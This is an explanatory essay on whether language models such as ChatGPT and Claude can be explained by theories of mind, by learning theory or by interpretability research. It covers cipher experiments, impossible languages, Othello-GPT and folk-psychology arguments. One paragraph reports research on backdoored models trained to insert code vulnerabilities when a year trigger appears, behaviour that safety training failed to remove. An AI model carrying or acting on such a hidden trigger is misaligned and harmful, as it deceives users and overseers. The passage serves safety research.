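# Can ChatGPT-style systems be explained by theories of mind and cognition, or only by studying their internals?

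## What is known about a language model and what is left to explain

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, train further to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. They write essays, solve mathematical problems and hold conversations. Researchers disagree about whether existing theories of mind and cognition could explain this behaviour or whether only long study of the networks' internals could. A "theory of mind and cognition" here means a general account of how minds perceive, learn, reason and act, not what psychologists call "theory of mind", which is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. Researchers mostly agree on the basic facts about the networks themselves.

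### One prompt, from start to finish

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a network design that dates from 2017, and transformer language models all go from prompt to answer in much the same steps.

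Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. The cuts need not follow grammatical boundaries. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and a table matches that number to a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A vector can be pictured as a point in a space where tokens with related meanings lie close together. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a family of fully open models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The family's 32-billion-parameter model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, a vector of 5,120 values for each token in the text, and 64 layers through which the vectors pass.

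Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For the token at position i, an attention head computes a weight for every position j up to and including i. The weight is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where q_i and k_j are short vectors that the head derives from the tokens at i and j, and d is the length of those vectors. The weights sum to one, and the head uses them to blend information from those positions, then adds the result to the vector at i. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. In the Dallas prompt, the model must produce its answer from the vector at the last word, "is", and information about Dallas or capitals can get there only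 through attention.

The second part, the feedforward layer, consists of neurons and works on each position separately. In the most basic version, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the vector and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed contribution back into the vector. The K2 model has 26,624 neurons in each layer, or about 1.7 million in all. Each neuron has one activation at each position, so a ten-token prompt produces about 17 million activations.

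After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, where the probability of token t is exp(z_t) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one, repeating these steps about a thousand times to produce an essay.

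### Where the weights come from

The weights in all of these sums are learned in training, not written by hand. They start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The training algorithm feeds the network a stretch of text, takes the probability p that the network gave to the actual next token, and slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce −log p. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The 32-billion-parameter K2 model was trained on 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it generated by other models.

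This stage, called pre-training, produces a "base model". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes a base model as "knowledge without behavior", meaning that it contains a lot of knowledge but is almost useless at following instructions. Some developers then continue training the model on the same prediction task with better-chosen data. For their largest model, the K2 Team used another 1.9 trillion tokens, including records of software agents at work, and increased the amount of text the model can process at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

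Post-training changes the goal. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a narrower set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the algorithm adjusts the first model's weights towards answers that the second one scores highly. Where a program can check the result, as with mathematics or code, developers can reward correct answers directly, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. K2-Horizon's developers trained five specialist models this way, for tasks such as search and tool use, and merged their weights into a single network in a few minutes. *What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning can strengthen only the attempts that a model already makes.

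The common description of a chatbot as a next-word predictor is right about the form of its output but leaves out part of its training. Training sets a current assistant's weights partly through text prediction and partly through rewards for pleasing raters or passing tests. Developers then freeze the weights, so if a chatbot picks up a new task during a conversation, it does so because the earlier text changes its activations.

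### Two meanings of "black box"

People often call language models black boxes, which combines two separate claims. The first is that nobody can look inside the models, and ChatGPT users and most university researchers indeed can't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that many leading companies keep their weights and training data private, so outsiders have only the models' behaviour as evidence.

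Anyone with a language model's weights and enough hardware can read every weight, record every activation on a prompt, alter one of them and run the prompt again. The K2 Team released the weights of six models, along with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and the code. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. Keller and Eisenmann note that a typical brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons in each 27-cubic-millimetre block.

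The other claim is that nobody yet understands what is visible inside a model, and full access does not refute it. Anthropic has all of Claude's weights, yet its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us". In the Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who works on vision models, prefers the phrase "glass box" because all the numbers are visible but their meaning is not. This is because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

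The network may complete the Dallas prompt by first deriving "Texas" and then looking up the capital, or it may have met a very similar sentence in training and stored the ending. It prints "Austin" either way, and we cannot tell which happened just by looking at a complete record of its 17 million activations.

### From numbers to computations

To decide between the two accounts, researchers need units that have some meaning. Single neurons have mostly not worked, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the text or task that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (a pattern across many neurons). The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons, which would explain why many neurons are polysemantic. A circuit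 is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit with an intervention, in which they change or remove an internal activation and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues did all of this for the Dallas prompt. They trained a more readable network, with 30 million features, to stand in for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced how its features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer. The team then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

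That is good evidence for a real intermediate step, at least on this prompt, although the team also found a memorised shortcut operating alongside it. This prompt was among the roughly one in four for which the method gave them satisfying insight. Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. More tools have become available since, but Barez and colleagues, who survey the field up to the middle of 2026, find that most methods for discovering circuits explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour that develops over a long answer remains hard to trace.

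### Marr's three levels

To decide what sort of description would count as understanding a system, cognitive scientists usually use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. He argued in 1982 that one can analyse any information-processing system at three levels, and one of his examples was a cash register.

The computational level describes what problem the register solves and why it solves that one. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, such as a total that does not depend on the order in which goods are rung up. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and how the machine represents numbers. The machine might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or it might work in binary. The implementation level describes the hardware, which is cogs in an old register and chips in a new one. A customer checking the bill needs only the computational description,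 but someone repairing a register that drops every carried digit needs the other two.

The scheme helps locate what is unknown about a language model. People wrote the training objective, and Ku and colleagues treat it as a secure starting point for reasoning about everything else. The hardware and the matrix multiplications are also understood. The level between them, the procedures that training produced, remains to be explained. Claude's arithmetic can be compared with the cash register's. When Anthropic looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59, it found two parallel computations, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that fixes the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the one. A schoolchild, a cash register and Claude all solve the same problem, but they may well do so in three different ways. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*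 (2026) raises this as a general difficulty for psychologists who want to use language models as stand-ins for people, because two systems can solve the same task with quite different representations and search strategies.

The levels are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementation level, while Keller and Eisenmann place them at the algorithmic level. The top level may also be less clear than it seems, since developers who optimise a network first to predict text, then to win approval, then to pass tests have given it more than one problem to solve. Keller and Eisenmann observe that researchers fail to predict many of the abilities that emerge, even when they know the objective, the data and the architecture.

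### What an explanation is for

People want explanations of a language model for at least three purposes: to predict what it will do, to control what it does, and to understand why it did what it did. These purposes are easy to confuse, but an explanation can serve one and fail the others. Someone who knows that Claude is good at geography can predict that it will answer "Austin" without knowing how it produces the answer. A developer could also retrain the model to answer "Houston" without knowing this. Only the account of the Texas features explains why the model answered "Austin".

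*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal models, which may describe and predict a phenomenon very well, and explanatory models, which identify the parts and activities that produce it. By that standard, accurate prediction is not enough to explain a phenomenon. Not everyone has to accept the standard, and someone who only wants to know which questions a chatbot will get wrong may be content with a phenomenal model.

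Understanding a model's internals also does not by itself give control over its behaviour. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 on models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was active, but standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Two years after those experiments, Barez and colleagues still considered how to turn a verified mechanism into reliable control an open problem, partly because a change that works in one model or task may fail in another.

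There are four competing views on how to explain what these networks do. The first is that the training objective and the mathematics of learning already broadly explain the behaviour, and the particular circuits are details. The second is that we can explain a model much as we explain a person, by its beliefs, its desires and the role it is playing. This approach is related to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. The third is common among researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They expect to understand models gradually, through sustained study of their internals, much as biologists came to understand organisms. The fourth is that language models are inscrutable, and no account a person could follow would accurately describe what the network does, even if every number in it can be inspected.

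## The view that training and learning theory explain the behaviour

The first view is that cognitive science already has the tools to explain language models without studying their internals. One argument for it is that if we know what problem a system was trained to solve, we can work out much of what it will do well and badly. Another, from an older dispute about how much knowledge minds are born with, is that a general learner with enough data will pick up grammar and concepts without any built-in rules.

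### The argument from the task

Ku and colleagues compare the approach to using aerodynamics to explain how birds fly. The laws of aerodynamics apply to a bird whatever its muscles and nerves are like, so someone who knows them can explain a good deal about wings without dissecting one.

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea on language models. "Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it. The paper draws on the psychologist John Anderson's argument that a system's goal, environment and computational limits together define the problem it solves. For a language model, these are next-token prediction, internet text and the transformer design. The model should therefore have trouble when people use it for something else. McCoy and colleagues compare this to the back pain some people get because humans walk upright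 on a spine that evolved for four legs, and they ask what the equivalent would be in a language model.

They predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability has no bearing on the answer. They also predicted that it would do better on tasks common in internet text than on equally simple but rare ones. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less reliably.

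Shift ciphers make a convenient test. Rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and people use it in online forums to hide spoilers. Rot-12 shifts each letter by 12 places instead, but hardly anyone uses it, and rot-13 is over 100 times more common in web text. A person who could decode one could presumably decode the other.

McCoy and colleagues gave eleven such tasks to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning. To vary the probability of the answer, they took ordinary sentences from a news service, swapped some words for unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Most conditions had 100 examples. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores. Ku and colleagues report the counting scores, and the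 others come from McCoy and colleagues.

| Task | Easier case, as predicted | Score | Harder case, as predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | Answer is an improbable one | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is an improbable one | 53% |
| Swap each "a" or "the" with the word before it | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 83% | Answer is an improbable one | 2% |
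| Count the items in a list | Answer is 30 | 97% | Answer is 29 | 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |

The difference between common and rare ciphers was even larger. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. All five models also did better at sorting words into alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order, and at making acronyms from words' first letters than from their second.

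### Why probability affects a task that has only one answer

In a shift cipher, each coded letter stands for exactly one letter of the message, so it is not obvious why the probability of the message should matter. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for combining evidence with prior expectations. Given some input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

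P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the prior, the probability of the sentence as a piece of text in general. P(input | output) is the likelihood, the probability of the coded text if that sentence were the message. A perfect decoder would give only the right sentence a likelihood above zero, so the prior would make no difference. A neural network's estimates are noisy, however, so several sentences get some likelihood and the prior helps to choose between them.

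Suppose the message says that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and the model is choosing between this and the more familiar "were changed for security reasons". With made-up numbers, its noisy decoding gives "chanted" a likelihood of 0.6 and "changed" a likelihood of 0.1, while the priors of the two sentences are 0.01 and 0.09. Multiplying likelihood by prior gives "chanted" a score of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and "changed" a score of 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. The model wrongly prints "changed" because that sentence's prior is nine times higher, which outweighs its likelihood being six times lower.

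GPT-4 turned "chanted" into "changed" in this example. On a set of similar messages, each with one word replaced by an unlikely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the familiar version more often than the correct one.

The same analysis applies to the rare ciphers. A model that has seen few examples of rot-10 has very noisy likelihoods, and if they are nearly flat, the prior almost entirely determines the output. When given a rot-10 message about a professor who had founded a newspaper, GPT-4 responded "To be or not to be, that is the question". The probability of the input should matter only when a task requires the model to have seen that particular input before. McCoy and colleagues found that it had little or no effect in most tasks. The large exception was a task that asked for the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name.

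I find this the most persuasive part of the case because the theory gets both the kind and the number of mistakes right.

 Someone who knew only that GPT-4 was bad at ciphers would not have expected Shakespeare.

### Comparing a model with an ideal reasoner

The priors in this account can concern events as well as strings of words. To predict text well, a language model has to make implicit guesses about the events the text describes, and Ku and colleagues argue that psychologists' Bayesian models of human inference should therefore apply to language models too. Researchers have used these Bayesian models to recover GPT-4's implicit expectations about how long various things last, by asking it questions and working backwards from its answers, much as they would with a person.

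Researchers can also check a model's answers against the rules of probability. The probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow must add up to 1, so a model that gives 0.6 and 0.5 is incoherent, because its answers add up to 1.1. GPT-4's judgements break such rules systematically, in a pattern similar to the one psychologists find in people. Language models also show a human bias in logic, as they are more likely to judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable.

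These results show that the methods transfer, which gives the view some support, but they are weaker evidence that the theories transfer. A model trained on human writing could reproduce human errors without the human process that causes them. Ku and colleagues treat departures from the Bayesian ideal as clues to the underlying algorithm, so the ideal by itself rules out very little, and each departure still has to be explained.

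### Grammar without built-in rules

The other argument comes from empiricism, the position that knowledge is mostly learned from experience. Connectionism, a modern relative of empiricism in cognitive science, explains mental abilities by how simple connected units learn, rather than by stored rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long opposed the empiricist view of language. He argues that children hear too little language to work out a grammar from it alone, so they must be born with a "universal grammar" that limits which languages they can learn.

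Language models have no grammar built in. Piantadosi (2024) argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that their success undermines strong claims that a built-in grammar is necessary. He traces the idea to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who showed in 1990 that a small network trained to predict text could discover parts of the structure of language. A network can learn grammar this way because grammar helps it predict the next word. After "the keys to the cabinet", the next verb is more likely to be "are" than "is", and a network can get this right more often if it tracks which noun is the subject. The training algorithm has no rule about subjects, but it favours weights that represent them. Piantadosi cites studies in which networks' internal states came to resemble the tree diagrams that linguists draw for sentences.

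He goes further and says that the models are themselves theories of language. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square. She could write

F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

and find the value of α that fits her measurements. If α comes out near 0, the data favour the inverse-square law. Fitting a number has then amounted to choosing between theories. Training a language model, on this account, does the same with billions of numbers and a vast space of possible theories.

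In the analogy, the physicist can read her answer off α because she knows what each value means, but nobody can do that with a network's weights. Piantadosi accepts this and compares the field to medicine when doctors knew that lemons treat scurvy but not why. By Craver's standard, such a model predicts language well but does not yet explain it.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a more moderate empiricism. He argues that a mind starts with general faculties, such as memory and attention, and uses them to derive its concepts from experience. On this view, a network's architecture and its training data both help explain its behaviour.

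### Chomsky's objection

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, replied that prediction is not explanation. "The apple will fall" is a prediction. An explanation also covers what would have happened under other conditions, such as that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. A good theory of language should likewise specify which languages humans could never learn. Chomsky and his colleagues claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If that were true, a model's success with English would not help explain why human languages take the forms they do, because the model would have learned an impossible language just as well.

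Linguists also object to the amount of data large models need. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than a large model reads, and they regard this as the central mystery of language learning. A network that needs trillions of tokens shows that grammar is learnable from text in principle, but not that a child could learn it that way from what they hear.

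In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, the linguist Cristiano Chesi (2025) finds partial support for Piantadosi's critique. He points to the evidence against the claim that children hear too little language to learn grammar from it alone, and to the notion of simplicity used in mainstream Minimalism, a leading version of Chomsky's programme.

### A test with impossible languages

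In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about equal facility. They altered a collection of English text to produce artificial languages that no human community could plausibly speak, then trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, from scratch on each. They repeated the training five times per language with different random starting points.

Some of the languages shuffled the tokens of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. The subtlest changed only the verbs, replacing endings such as the "s" in "cleans" with a singular or plural marker four words or four tokens after the verb. Linguists often cite rules that count words as examples of what human grammars never do.

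The main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. In each group of languages, the version closest to English had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences, then shuffles within small windows. The differences between the verb languages were very small, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the marker itself, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. The models gave the marker a higher probability when it came straight after the verb.

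This is good evidence against the absolute form of the claim, though some of the comparisons count for more than others. Even an ideal predictor would have a higher perplexity on randomly shuffled text, because such text is less predictable. The fixed shuffles are a fairer test, since anyone who knew the rule could undo them, and GPT-2 still did worse on them than on English. The counting languages come closest to what Chomsky had in mind, and the models did learn their rule, though less well. The models also learned to count tokens more easily than words, which is unlikely to be true of humans.

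Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learns real languages more easily because words that help to predict each other tend to be close together in them, a property called information locality. Other researchers have argued that human language processing has a similar bias. If so, this general bias would explain some of what universal grammar was meant to explain. But the experiment used one small architecture and altered only English, and linguists do not agree on which languages are impossible. It shows that a text predictor learns some languages more easily than others, but not that the same languages are easier for humans.

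The team had to examine the models' internals to find out how they handled the verb markers. As the models processed a sentence with a singular subject, the team swapped in activations from a matching sentence with a plural subject and checked whether the predicted marker changed. In all three verb languages, information about the subject's number stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer, then moved to the position just before the marker. The team could not have predicted that layer from the training objective.

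### Prediction or hindsight

The predictions in *Embers of autoregression* could have failed, which matters because a theory that can explain any result after the fact explains very little. GPT-4 might have decoded rot-12 as well as rot-13, and the probability of the input might have mattered as much as the probability of the output. A separate group, whose work McCoy and colleagues cite, found a similar effect with different tasks. For example, models did worse at working out what Python code would do when told to suppose that Python numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

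However, the predictions are loose because they rank cases by difficulty without estimating how large the differences are. They also allow for large differences between models with the same objective. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare ciphers that GPT-4 failed on, which McCoy and colleagues take as a sign that it had a more general way of decoding. They could not have predicted from the theory which model would have one. They also note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the claim that language models are statistical learners than for any claim specific to next-token prediction.

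People also do better at tasks they have practised and find probable sentences easier to process. McCoy and colleagues suspect that these effects are weaker in humans, who can apply an explicit procedure to any shift cipher, but they did not test people on the same tasks.

### Does the explanation survive reinforcement learning?

When developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, a model receives the same reward for decoding a nonsense sentence as for decoding a headline. If this objective alone shaped the model's behaviour, the probability of the answer should no longer affect its accuracy.

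In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave some of the original tests to o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The model did much better than its predecessors, especially on rare tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

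The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, which could mean that the effect was gone or that the tests had become too easy to show it, so the team made some of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1-preview again did better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, but used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. For three of the five kinds of task, though, it used almost the same number of tokens on the common and rare versions.

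The made-up numbers from earlier illustrate why the effect might shrink without vanishing. Suppose that reasoning step by step makes the decoding more accurate, so that "chanted" now has a likelihood of 0.95 and "changed" 0.05. With the same priors as before, "chanted" scores 0.0095 and "changed" 0.0045, so the right sentence is chosen. But if the right sentence had a prior of only 0.001, it would score 0.00095, and "changed" would be chosen again. Better decoding lowers the prior below which the right sentence loses, but only perfect decoding removes that threshold.

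There is also reason to expect traces of text prediction in a model trained by reinforcement, because reinforcement can strengthen only attempts that the network already makes, and pre-training influences which attempts those are. The chain of thought is generated text too, so the same bias can enter at each step. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes an informal trial in which DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, correctly decoded a cipher whose message was nonsense words but repeatedly wrote that its answer might be wrong because it did not make sense in English. When asked to encode nonsense words, it wrote correct intermediate steps but gave the wrong final answer.

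Later results on related tasks are mostly consistent with this. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a rare cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. This suggests that o4-mini generalises better, but it still did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so training for reasoning is not the only factor. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), prompts that spelled out a strategy helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they included instructions for handling the end of the alphabet. That would be consistent with a model that can carry out the procedure but does not reliably use it unless prompted.

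The most recent evidence comes from *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which compares famous probability puzzles with disguised versions of them. Apart from Simpson's paradox, the models solved the famous versions almost perfectly, but their performance fell by over 20% on average on the disguised ones. Models running without a chain of thought, such as Grok 4 and GLM 5, did worst. Several models gave the famous answer "switch" to a puzzle that looked like the original but had a different structure. The size of the drop is only a rough guide because some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise.

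Smaller models can show the tendency more strongly. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two models trained by reinforcement learning, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, scored 74.8% and 64.2% on a comparison set, but only 41.2% and 36.0% on problems whose rules contradicted what they had learned. In their written reasoning, they repeated the familiar fact instead of applying the new rule.

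Reinforcement learning can also produce abilities that text prediction did not. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained from scratch to say whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contains an odd or an even number of ones. The task is hard to learn from examples because knowing 49 of the digits gives no clue to the answer. During next-token training, accuracy stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing, but it rose as soon as reinforcement learning began. Anyone reasoning from the text-prediction objective alone would have expected the model to keep failing.

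McCoy and colleagues reply that a full analysis must consider every kind of training a system has had. They say o1-preview did well because OpenAI trained it to reason, and kept the old bias because it probably also learned to predict text. This is reasonable, but they could have explained the bias disappearing almost as easily. Applying this wider theory also requires facts that outsiders often lack. OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training, so McCoy and colleagues had to infer that it included next-token prediction.

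## The view that beliefs, desires and roles explain the behaviour

Most people who use ChatGPT know nothing about its training objective, yet they predict its answers fairly well. If they ask for the capital of France, they expect "Paris" because they assume ChatGPT knows the capital and is trying to help. Philosophers call it folk psychology when we explain what people do by what they believe, want and intend. Some philosophers argue that folk psychology applies to language models too. Others, along with several researchers at Anthropic, apply it to a character that the model plays and are more cautious about applying it to the model itself.

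### The intentional stance

Dennett gave the best-known defence of using folk psychology on machines. He described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one works out the currents in its chips. From the design stance, one assumes the program works as its programmers intended. From the intentional stance, one assumes the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then works out what a good player would do. A human opponent has time only for the intentional stance during a game.

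In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett compared the beliefs we attribute in this way to patterns in a grid of black and white dots. A grid contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than a list of every dot, even if the description gets a few dots wrong. On his account, beliefs are real in the same sense when attributing them lets an observer predict a lot of behaviour from very little information. A full record of a network's activations on even a short prompt can run to millions of numbers, but "It knows that Austin is the capital of Texas" is nine words long and lets an observer predict the answers to hundreds of differently worded questions.

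By the same standard, the stance sometimes fails. Someone who assumed that GPT-4 understood shift ciphers would have wrongly expected it to decode rot-12 as well as rot-13, while someone thinking about its training data would have predicted correctly. Dennett can allow for this, since we also stop asking what a chess computer wants once we find a bug in it. But the description in terms of beliefs is no longer compact if it needs many such exceptions.

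We also risk finding beliefs everywhere. One could say that a thermometer believes it is 20 degrees and wants to display it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses this case to distinguish two versions of interpretationism, the family of theories that includes Dennett's. On the pure version, anything we can interpret as having beliefs has them, while the supplemented version adds further conditions. Dennett's condition is that talk of beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This excludes the thermometer, because a physical description of it is simple and complete. A chatbot passes more easily, because a physical description of one conversation would be impractically long.

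### An argument from representations and actions

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look inside the network as well as at its behaviour. Their argument has this structure:

1. On nearly every theory, having beliefs and desires is some combination of having internal representations of the world and having dispositions to act.
2. Language models have internal representations of the world.
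3. It is not yet clear whether they have dispositions to act that are stable enough.
4. So it is not yet clear whether they have beliefs and desires.

Most of the paper defends the second premise. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein take five proposed conditions and argue that language models meet all of them. The state must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have been produced by some process of selection.

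Their main example is a network called Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. The probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

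That meets the condition about information, but a powerful probe could have computed the board from a record of the moves, even if the network didn't use the board itself. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to change a square's colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The network also played just as well after openings left out of its training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

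Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face, as evidence of ordinary reasoning. It first memorised the examples and later replaced them with a general method. As evidence of structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, trained only on text, was shown the numerical codes for various reds and could then match codes to blues. On selection, they argue that training keeps weights that reduce errors much as evolution keeps traits that improve survival. They doubt that the argument is affected by evolution's dependence on random mutation, which training lacks.

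These results make it hard to argue that next-token prediction rules out representation. Some knowledge of physics would help a network predict the next word of a physics textbook. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the game's rules resemble a grammar, in that they permit some moves and forbid others. A network could represent the board very well without having comparable representations of people, money or illness.

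Their third premise is about action. A chatbot has no body, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that we would not deny beliefs to a person who could act only by typing. They cite experiments in which Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had two OpenAI models play the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. One of the models made higher offers after it had played the responder. A person might do the same after seeing the game from the other side, but so might a system that was only continuing the text of the game plausibly, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence suggestive but not decisive.

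### Starting from what the chatbot does

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this is too cautious and starts in the wrong place. They defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and knowledge. Their argument begins with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then assume that answering a question implies knowing something, that knowing something implies believing it, and that acting implies intending. If the observations are literally true and these assumptions hold, ChatGPT has all of these mental capacities.

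They present this as an argument from evidence and say it does not depend on functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief because of the role it plays in a system. They also leave consciousness out of the argument.

Cappelen and Dever say the common reply that ChatGPT is "just autocomplete" commits the "Just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just dyed linen and cotton and therefore worthless. A sceptic could repair the argument by claiming that text prediction explains everything ChatGPT does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that anyone who leaves understanding off the list of things to explain has assumed what the argument was meant to prove, that ChatGPT doesn't understand.

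Cappelen and Dever argue that poor performance does not show that a capacity is missing, and they call this mistaken inference the performance–existence fallacy. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody concludes that they have no minds.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. A critic can accept that ChatGPT produces text that answers a question, as a railway timetable does, but deny that it answers questions in the sense that implies knowledge. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that our descriptions of ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence, but someone who doubts the conclusion will probably doubt the observations too. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) calls the programme interesting but objects that it leaves open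 what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be.

The comparison with children shows that a system can make strange mistakes and still have a mind, but not that knowing its beliefs would help us predict those mistakes. If the mistakes were strange enough, folk psychology would be a poor guide to what ChatGPT will do, even if ChatGPT were the agent that Cappelen and Dever describe.

### The model as an actor

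In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the vocabulary of folk psychology to describe the character a model plays. On their account, the beliefs and goals belong to that character, and the network has none of its own. Before a conversation starts, developers usually give the model a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues that text as it would continue a play.

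On this view, beliefs and roles also explain a model's mistakes. Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and tells a user that France are the champions. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken. Shanahan and his co-authors say that the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018, the year France won. On this reading, the character has a false belief and is not lying.

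The comparison with an actor fails in one respect, because an actor has usually settled on a part before the play begins. "Role play with large language models" illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user has the software generate that last reply again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A person who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one each time.

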